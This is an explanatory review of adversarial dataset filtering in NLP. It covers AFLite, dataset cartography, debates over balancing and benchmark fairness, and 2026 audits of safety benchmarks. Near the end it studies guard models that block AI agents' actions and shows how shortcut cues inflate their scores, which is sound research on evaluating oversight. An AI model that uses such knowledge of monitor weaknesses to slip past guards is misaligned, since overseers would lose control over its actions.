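An ideal filter, which Le Bras and colleagues called AFOPT, would find the subset with the lowest representation bias among all those of at least a chosen size. No computer can do this for a realistic dataset. Calculating R exactly for even one subset would require training a classifier for every possible choice of T. The filter would also have to compare subsets, and a dataset of 47,000 examples has 2^47,000 of them, a number with more than 14,000 digits.

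The first difficulty has a partial solution. If T always has the same size, every example is equally likely to be in it, and the representation bias is a sum of one term per example:

p(i) = (1/|S|) × average over choices of T that contain i [ 1 if the prediction for i is correct, 0 if not ]

R(S) = sum of p(i) over all examples i in S

Here |S| is the number of examples, and p(i) is the predictability score of example i. Suppose a dataset has four examples, and classifiers predict them correctly 90%, 80%, 50% and 40% of the time. Its representation bias is the average of these rates, 0.65. Deleting the first example lowers it to about 0.57 if the other three rates stay the same.

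AFLite estimates these rates from a limited number of random splits (64 for WinoGrande) and leaves out the factor 1/|S|, which doesn't affect the ranking. It handles the second difficulty with a shortcut, deleting the highest-scoring examples in each round. Each deletion also removes a training example, which changes the other rates. AFLite recalculates them only in the next round and doesn't look ahead, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

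To test AFLite on a known artifact, Le Bras and colleagues generated points in concentric circles and labeled them by circle. A linear classifier can't separate circles, but they added extra features that revealed the label for 75% of the points. On the version with the widest gap between circles, filtering reduced the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a classifier that can learn circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had removed the shortcut and left most of the real task. The test favored AFLite, though, because the researchers had deliberately built the kind of artifact that a linear classifier detects.

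### SNLI, MultiNLI, QNLI and ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues then filtered SNLI three times, using embeddings from models of increasing strength. The weakest embeddings came from an older NLI model built on GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. For each version, they trained models on the filtered training data and tested them on development data filtered in the same way. The table also shows the results of training on a random subset of SNLI, as a control for the smaller amount of data:

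| | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered with GloVe | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

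RoBERTa's score fell 30 points on the version filtered with its own embeddings. Reducing the training data alone lowered it by only about 4 points, so nearly all of the drop came from which examples AFLite kept. Filtering also lowered the hypothesis-only model's score, although AFLite was not set up to look for clues in the hypothesis. As with HellaSwag, the difficulty depended on the model used for filtering. RoBERTa scored 16 points higher on the version filtered with GloVe than on the one filtered with RoBERTa.

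Filtering in repeated rounds also made the remaining examples harder for RoBERTa. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the most predictable examples in a single pass, using one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on those that remained, about 10 points more than after the full procedure.

Filtering also made other datasets harder. RoBERTa had scored over 90% on both MultiNLI and QNLI, a task in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. After filtering, it scored 66.2% on MultiNLI and 77.7% on QNLI. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. By comparison, it scored 78.8% when trained on a random subset of equal size. AFLite tended to delete typical pictures and keep unusual ones, such as a cocoon among the monarch butterflies.

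### Why people also scored lower

Le Bras and colleagues calculated human accuracy on SNLI from the five labels that annotators had given each validation example. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% on the filtered data, so annotators disagreed with the official label almost twice as often (22% of the time, up from 12%). Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that AFLite may delete genuinely easy examples, and suggested that future methods should try to keep human accuracy unchanged.

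Their own examples support this. AFLite deleted a pair in which the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." The inference is sound, and a model can get it right without relying on an artifact. Gururangan and colleagues had similarly warned about deleting examples that depend on a dog being an animal. AFLite kept a pair with the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", labeled "neutral", though many people would call it entailment. When a label is doubtful or wrong, classifiers that choose the more sensible answer are marked wrong, so AFLite can treat the example as hard and keep it.

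Some of RoBERTa's drop from 92.6% to 62.6% probably comes from the loss of sound, easy examples and a larger share of questionable ones, so the drop doesn't measure how much artifacts had inflated its score. Still, human accuracy fell by about 10 points, compared with 30 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa had scored higher than people on the full SNLI but scored 15 points lower than they did on the filtered version.

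### Does filtered training data make better models?

If models learn to rely on artifacts, a model trained on filtered data should do better on out-of-distribution tests, which other researchers collected independently. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a less strictly filtered version of SNLI with 182,000 examples and tested it on HANS, a set of NLI examples that mislead models relying on word overlap. Such an example might pair "The judge near the actor slept" with "The actor slept", which repeats part of the premise but doesn't follow from it.

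Training on filtered data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on all three types of trap in HANS. It rose from 88.4% to 94.1% on hypotheses that reuse the premise's words in any order, from 28.2% to 46.3% on those that copy a run of words, and from 21.7% to 38.5% on those that copy a complete grammatical unit. Training on a random subset of the same size gave only 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8%.

These are large gains from a third of the data, but the last figure had a standard deviation of 15 points across training runs. Le Bras and colleagues also counted only cases in which the hypothesis doesn't follow, so a model that simply answered "entailment" less often would have improved too. On two other collections of NLI tests, models trained on the filtered data did about as well as those trained on the full data, slightly better on some parts and slightly worse on others. On Adversarial NLI, for which people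 wrote hypotheses to fool models, filtering raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first of three rounds and by 1 to 3 points in the other two.

For images, training on the full data worked clearly better. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, EfficientNet-B7 scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, compared with 10.4% after training on filtered data and 8.5% after training on a random subset of equal size. Le Bras and colleagues pointed out that RoBERTa had already learned from a large body of text before it was trained on SNLI. The image classifier had no such pretraining, so losing more than half of its training data hurt its performance more.

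### WinoGrande since 2020

Sakaguchi and colleagues had estimated that 2019 models would need more than 118,000 training problems to match people on WinoGrande. Better models later matched people without extra training problems. Kocijan and colleagues noted in 2022 that Unicorn, a system based on the language model T5, had reached 91.2% on the leaderboard. *ST-MoE* (2022) reported 96.1% on the development set for a fine-tuned model with 269 billion parameters, about 2 points above the human score.

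Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped Levesque develop the original challenge, argued that models had reached these scores without much progress in common sense. They also found that many of WinoGrande's filtered problems aren't true Winograd schemas. Some rely on associations, such as one in which the solver must decide whether a patient with anxiety or one with bipolar disorder had "terrible nerves". Others are badly written. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the solver must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square", which the sentence already states.

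AFLite also often deleted one sentence of a twin pair and kept the other, which removed the protection that pairing provides. Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote that about a third of the filtered problems have no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%.

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tested whether models could still solve the problems when they were reworded. They removed 82 of the 1,267 validation problems as invalid and rewrote the others so that the gap came at the end. All ten models they compared did worse on the new versions, with Llama 2 70B falling from 78% to 70%. Memorization doesn't seem to be the main cause, because scores also fell for another model family, Pythia, whose training data contained none of the validation problems.

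The scoring method may explain part of the drop. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues put each option in the gap and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words after it. With the gap at the end, no words follow, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. They consider this the better measure but acknowledge that the change could account for the lower scores. One flaw of the new measure is that a model may prefer a name simply because it is common.

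Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent score without task-specific training. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given options and writes no text, scored 91.4% on the validation set without seeing any example problems. That matches Unicorn's fine-tuned result on the test set, although Jev's training data are not public and may include WinoGrande. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 15.1 points lower when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning first. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 81.5% for the base version of its largest model and 78.9% for that model's predecessor, also without examples. WinoGrande can therefore still distinguish between models that haven't trained on it, four years after a fine-tuned model passed the human score.

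## 2020 to 2026: Dataset cartography and the dispute over measuring progress

AFLite treats hard but correctly labeled examples much like mislabeled ones, because simple classifiers tend to get both wrong. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) tried to distinguish them by tracking how a model's predictions for each example changed during training. They found that examples with fluctuating predictions were the most useful for training, and that those the model kept getting wrong were often mislabeled.

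### How a data map works

A neural network usually goes through its training data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After every epoch, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to the true label of each example. They summarized these probabilities as two numbers:

confidence(i) = (1/E) × sum over all epochs e of p(e, i)

variability(i) = √[ (1/E) × sum over all epochs e of (p(e, i) − confidence(i))² ]

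Here E is the number of epochs and p(e, i) is the probability of example i's true label after epoch e. Confidence is therefore the mean of the probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. Three invented examples, each followed for five epochs, show the main cases:

| Probability of the true label | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.28 | ambiguous |
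| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | easy to learn |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | hard to learn |

The probabilities in the first row add up to 2.6, so their mean is 0.52. Their squared distances from that mean average 0.078, and the square root of that is 0.28.

A data map plots variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. The points form a curve that bulges to the right, partly because probabilities must be between 0 and 1. An example with a confidence of 0.96 can't have a variability above about 0.2, and only examples with middling confidence can vary a lot. In all four datasets that the team mapped with RoBERTa, including SNLI and WinoGrande, most examples were in the easy corner, where confidence is high and variability is low.

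"Ambiguous" describes the model's behavior, though some of these examples are unclear to people too. The hard-to-learn region includes mislabeled examples. In one WinoGrande problem, Jason got into a deep financial hole, unlike Joel, because one of them managed his fortune poorly. The dataset labels the answer as Joel, but it should be Jason.

### Training on one region at a time

To find out what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande's unfiltered training data. They tested it on WinoGrande's validation set and on the original Winograd problems, which served as the out-of-distribution test:

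| Training data | WinoGrande | Original Winograd problems |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the data gave the best result on the original problems, better than training on the full dataset. But the margins are small. A lead of 1.6 points on 273 problems would be four or five more correct answers, and a random third did nearly as well as all the data.

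Results on other datasets support the finding. RoBERTa trained on the most ambiguous third of QNLI scored 83.9% on questions designed to mislead such models, compared with 81.7% when trained on all of QNLI and 78.3% when trained on a random third. On a separate set of NLI problems, training on the most ambiguous third of either SNLI or MultiNLI improved results by nearly 2 points over training on the full dataset. Accuracy on the datasets' own test questions barely changed. The method doesn't save computation at first, because drawing the map requires training a model on the full dataset.

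When the team trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, it performed at chance, although it could learn from random subsets of similar size. Replacing a tenth of the 17% with easy examples allowed the model to learn. It then did better on WinoGrande than a model trained on a random subset, but no better on the original Winograd problems. Easy examples, which AFLite is designed to delete, can therefore be necessary for a model to learn at all.

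### Finding wrong labels

Swayamdipta and colleagues also used confidence to search for labeling errors. They flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, retrained RoBERTa, and fitted a simple classifier to separate flipped from unflipped examples by confidence alone. They then ran this classifier on the original data. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the official labels or the classifier's predictions. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be wrong or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. For SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

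A flag is thus a good reason to check an example, but the lack of a flag is weaker evidence that an example is sound. The classifier flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples. (The paper describes sampling 50 flagged examples per dataset, which is impossible for WinoGrande.) If 13% of the rest are also faulty, the classifier found about 20 faulty examples and missed about 5,000. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, but the method clearly can't clean WinoGrande by itself.

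Two years later, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, proposed another way to measure difficulty without deleting anything. They fine-tune a model twice, once with the inputs and once with empty inputs, and compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the true label y of an example x:

PVI = log₂ p(y given x) − log₂ p(y given no input)

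PVI stands for pointwise V-information, where V is the type of model. With three equally common labels, the version without inputs gives each a probability of 1/3. If the version with inputs gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the input supplies 1.43 bits of usable information. If it gives 0.1, the PVI is −1.74, which can be a sign of a wrong label. Researchers can also locate artifacts by recomputing PVI after removing part of the input. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT could use.

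### What counts as an artifact

Researchers who remove artifacts have to decide which patterns are artifacts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, proposed a strict definition in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argued that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can also be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader has to read the whole sentence. By this definition, every correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact, even a sensible one.

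They then calculated how such correlations arise. Suppose a task has two labels, and people discard a share r of the sentences in which a certain word occurs with the negative label. The probability of the positive label given that word is then 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.2, the probability is 0.556 instead of 0.5. A standard test shows whether such a deviation could be chance:

z = (observed share − expected share) / √[ expected share × (1 − expected share) / n ]

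If the word occurs 100 times (n = 100), z is 1.1, which could easily be chance, but if it occurs 10,000 times, z is 11, which is too large to attribute to chance. Collecting more data from the same people therefore doesn't remove an artifact, and more artifacts are detectable in larger datasets. On SNLI, the test flagged many more words than PMI had, including common ones such as "for" and "to" that occur only slightly more often with one label.

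A weak correlation between a word and a label can be statistically significant and still have little effect on a model. To measure the effect, Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as its entire input. The 50 words most strongly correlated with a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 most weakly correlated words did. They acknowledge that such inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the words in full sentences.

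In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) doubted that removing such correlations could work. Schwartz had helped write the story cloze study, the 2018 paper on NLI artifacts and *Dataset Cartography*. In one of their examples, the training data consist of two positive phrases, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize the pairs, and then it will misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require each pair of words to occur equally often with both labels, which would leave nothing to learn from. In general, balancing all combinations up to the length of the longest text removes every learnable signal.

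They also questioned whether a perfectly balanced dataset is desirable, because it would keep a model from learning default assumptions, which are a large part of common sense. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume that the recipient is happy.

The argument is sound against complete balancing, but AFLite and data maps remove only some of the correlations. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can help models generalize. They leave open whether there is a point at which the artifacts are gone and the useful signal remains, and whether an algorithm could find it. People are less accurate on the AFLite-filtered version of SNLI, which suggests that AFLite did not find such a point.

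They proposed adding contexts such as negation and sarcasm, letting models decline to answer, and training on few or no examples of a task. The last has since become common, and developers now mostly test models on HellaSwag without fine-tuning them on it. A model tested this way can't learn artifacts from the training set, but it can still use clues in the answers.

### Filtered tests as a measure of progress

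Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that standard benchmarks were broken but argued that adversarially filtering test sets was the wrong way to fix them. A test that keeps only the examples one model gets wrong can leave out whole skills that the task requires, because that model has already mastered them. A later model could lack those skills and the test would not detect it.

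Such a test can also favor a model that makes different mistakes but is no better overall. Suppose model A fails on 20 of 100 questions, and researchers build a test from those 20. Model B also fails on 20 of the 100, but a different 20. On the new test, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, although both scored 80% on the original questions.

Bowman and Dahl preferred ordinary tests with better coverage, more reliable labels, more questions and separate checks for social bias. A few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions.

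Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, tested some of these concerns in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They adapted AFLite to filter only test questions and applied it to two NLI datasets and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They repeated the filtering with embeddings from 18 models, then scored all 18 on every filtered version.

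Filtering with stronger models made the test harder for nearly every model. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking also depended on which model was used for filtering. Almost every model fell several places when the test was filtered with its own embeddings, and none rose. Stronger filters also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons depended heavily on the most contentious labels.

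Phang and colleagues point out that part of the instability is expected when all scores are close to chance, because a few questions can then reverse the order. On the two multiple-choice tests, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. HellaSwag and WinoGrande resemble these tests more than they resemble the NLI datasets. Phang and colleagues concluded that filtered tests can be useful if researchers compare a wide range of models and don't judge a test's difficulty by the model that filtered it.

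Most of the evidence for filtering concerns training data. Models trained on AFLite's selection did better on HANS, and models trained on ambiguous examples did better on several independent tests. Gardner and colleagues called it "somewhat unsatisfying" to delete whole examples because of one word, but they found that the ambiguous part of SNLI had far fewer artifacts than a random sample of equal size. These results count against the claim that filtering achieves nothing, but they don't show that a filtered test ranks models fairly. The best defense of filtered test sets came at the start, when HellaSwag argued that such tests are temporary and that researchers should rebuild them as models improve.

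### Overclaiming and underclaiming

The 2018 paper on NLI artifacts had warned that researchers were overestimating progress. Bowman, who co-wrote it, later argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that many researchers had made the opposite error, responding to hype by describing language models as less capable than they were.

Some papers cited old failures as if they described current systems. In 2017, a reading comprehension system that scored 81 on SQuAD fell to 39 and 50 on two versions with misleading sentences added. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 on the original and 69 and 77 on the altered versions, but papers kept citing the 2017 result. Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers that analyzed pretrained models, all from one 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. On one small Winograd-style test, BERT had scored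 slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

Other researchers misread adversarial tests. If a model makes any mistakes, anyone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. The same can be done to a careful human annotator, who will sometimes disagree with the majority label. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests give no information about ability. AFLite avoids the extreme case by using weak classifiers, but he wrote that it can still distort scores by any amount. For example, RoBERTa's score fell 30 points on the version of SNLI filtered with its own embeddings.

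Bowman saw two dangers in underclaiming. Companies that can see a system working well will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't, even about real harms such as racial bias. And a field that understates its progress will be unprepared for much more capable systems, which some researchers consider potentially catastrophic. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure state which model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

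Bowman's paper documents misleading citations in detail, but it mostly argues that harms result, without measuring them. It is compatible with the earlier warning, because the same model can score too high on a test with artifacts and too low on a test built to defeat it. Bowman also stressed that hype remained a real problem.

### Audits of safety benchmarks in 2026

Researchers now look for the same kinds of clues in tests of AI safety. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited the newer version of TruthfulQA, in which a model chooses between a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. They measured six surface features of each answer, including length, number of negations and use of hedging words. A simple classifier given only these features, without the questions, picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy.

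Negation was the strongest clue. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so the true answer is often "no", and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this clue can be legitimate. The clues in other datasets were clearly accidental. In HaluEval QA, a test for made-up answers, the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

Audit-Prune is a method developed to clean TruthfulQA by weakening a pattern that lets a classifier tell true answers from false ones. It removes the question whose answers most strengthen the pattern, refits the classifier and repeats until the classifier is close to chance. It then puts back any questions that don't restore the pattern. Audit-Prune kept 476 questions and lowered the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, from 0.715 to 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing. Using AFLite to cut the dataset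 to the same size left an AUC of 0.603, but this comparison favors Audit-Prune because it directly targets the six features used for scoring.

A more independent test used 131 new questions in which the researchers reversed the usual style, so that false answers sounded like TruthfulQA's true ones. They trained nine classifiers, each built on a different language model's embeddings, to recognize true answers. Five did significantly better on these questions after training on the cleaned set than on the full one. The one based on Llama 3.2 3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below chance. On 131 naturally written questions, cleaning made no significant difference for any classifier.

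Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, found that simple cues often predicted the labels in tests of guards, models that decide whether to block an AI agent's actions. In one dataset, a rule that looked only at which tool the agent was using reached an F1 score of 0.901. F1 combines the share of flagged actions that are unsafe with the share of unsafe actions that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. On types of task excluded from its training data, the rule scored only 0.495, so it had learned little about safety in general.

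Scores also depended on whether researchers gave equal weight to each step or to each interaction. In another dataset, harmful interactions had over four times as many recorded steps as harmless ones. A guard's F1 was 0.902 when steps were weighted equally and 0.719 when interactions were. Calling every step unsafe would have scored 0.836 with steps weighted equally. The guard did have some real ability, since its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was slightly higher when interactions were weighted equally.

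Demirkiran and Ernstberger explicitly decline to call the benchmarks broken. As with hypothesis-only baselines, a cue that predicts the labels may not affect a guard's decisions, and some cues are legitimate evidence of risk. When they changed surface details of the inputs, one guard's decisions shifted noticeably, but those of two others barely changed.

### How Ai2 uses HellaSwag and WinoGrande now

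Ai2 still uses HellaSwag and WinoGrande to develop its open language models, the OLMo series, but mainly to compare base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) set Ai2's evaluation standard, which fixes details such as the wording of prompts and the choice of example questions because these can change scores considerably. The standard allows two formats. In the cloze format, which smaller base models need, the model assigns a probability to each answer separately. In the multiple-choice format, it sees all the answers and picks one. For OLMo 2, Ai2 ran both formats and reported the better result (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). *Olmo 3* (2025) lists HellaSwag and WinoGrande in its main suite for base models, with five example questions each.

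The newest results are in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which reports 79.0% on HellaSwag and 86.2% on WinoGrande, compared with 77.7% and 85.6% for Olmo 3. Nine of the ten models in the comparison score between 85.6% and 89.6% on WinoGrande. If Ai2 still uses the same 1,267 validation problems as for OLMo 2, Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 differ by about eight problems on WinoGrande, too few to show which is better.

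Ai2 has also studied which benchmarks are worth using for such comparisons. *Signal and Noise* (2025) analyzes 30 benchmarks and 375 open models with between 60 million and 32 billion parameters. Signal is how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and noise is how much its scores fluctuate at random during training. When a benchmark had a higher ratio of signal to noise, results from small models predicted more reliably which design would work better at a larger size. Removing noisy parts of a benchmark also made it more reliable. This is a kind of filtering too, but it selects questions that consistently distinguish between models, whereas adversarial filtering selects questions that a model tends to get wrong.
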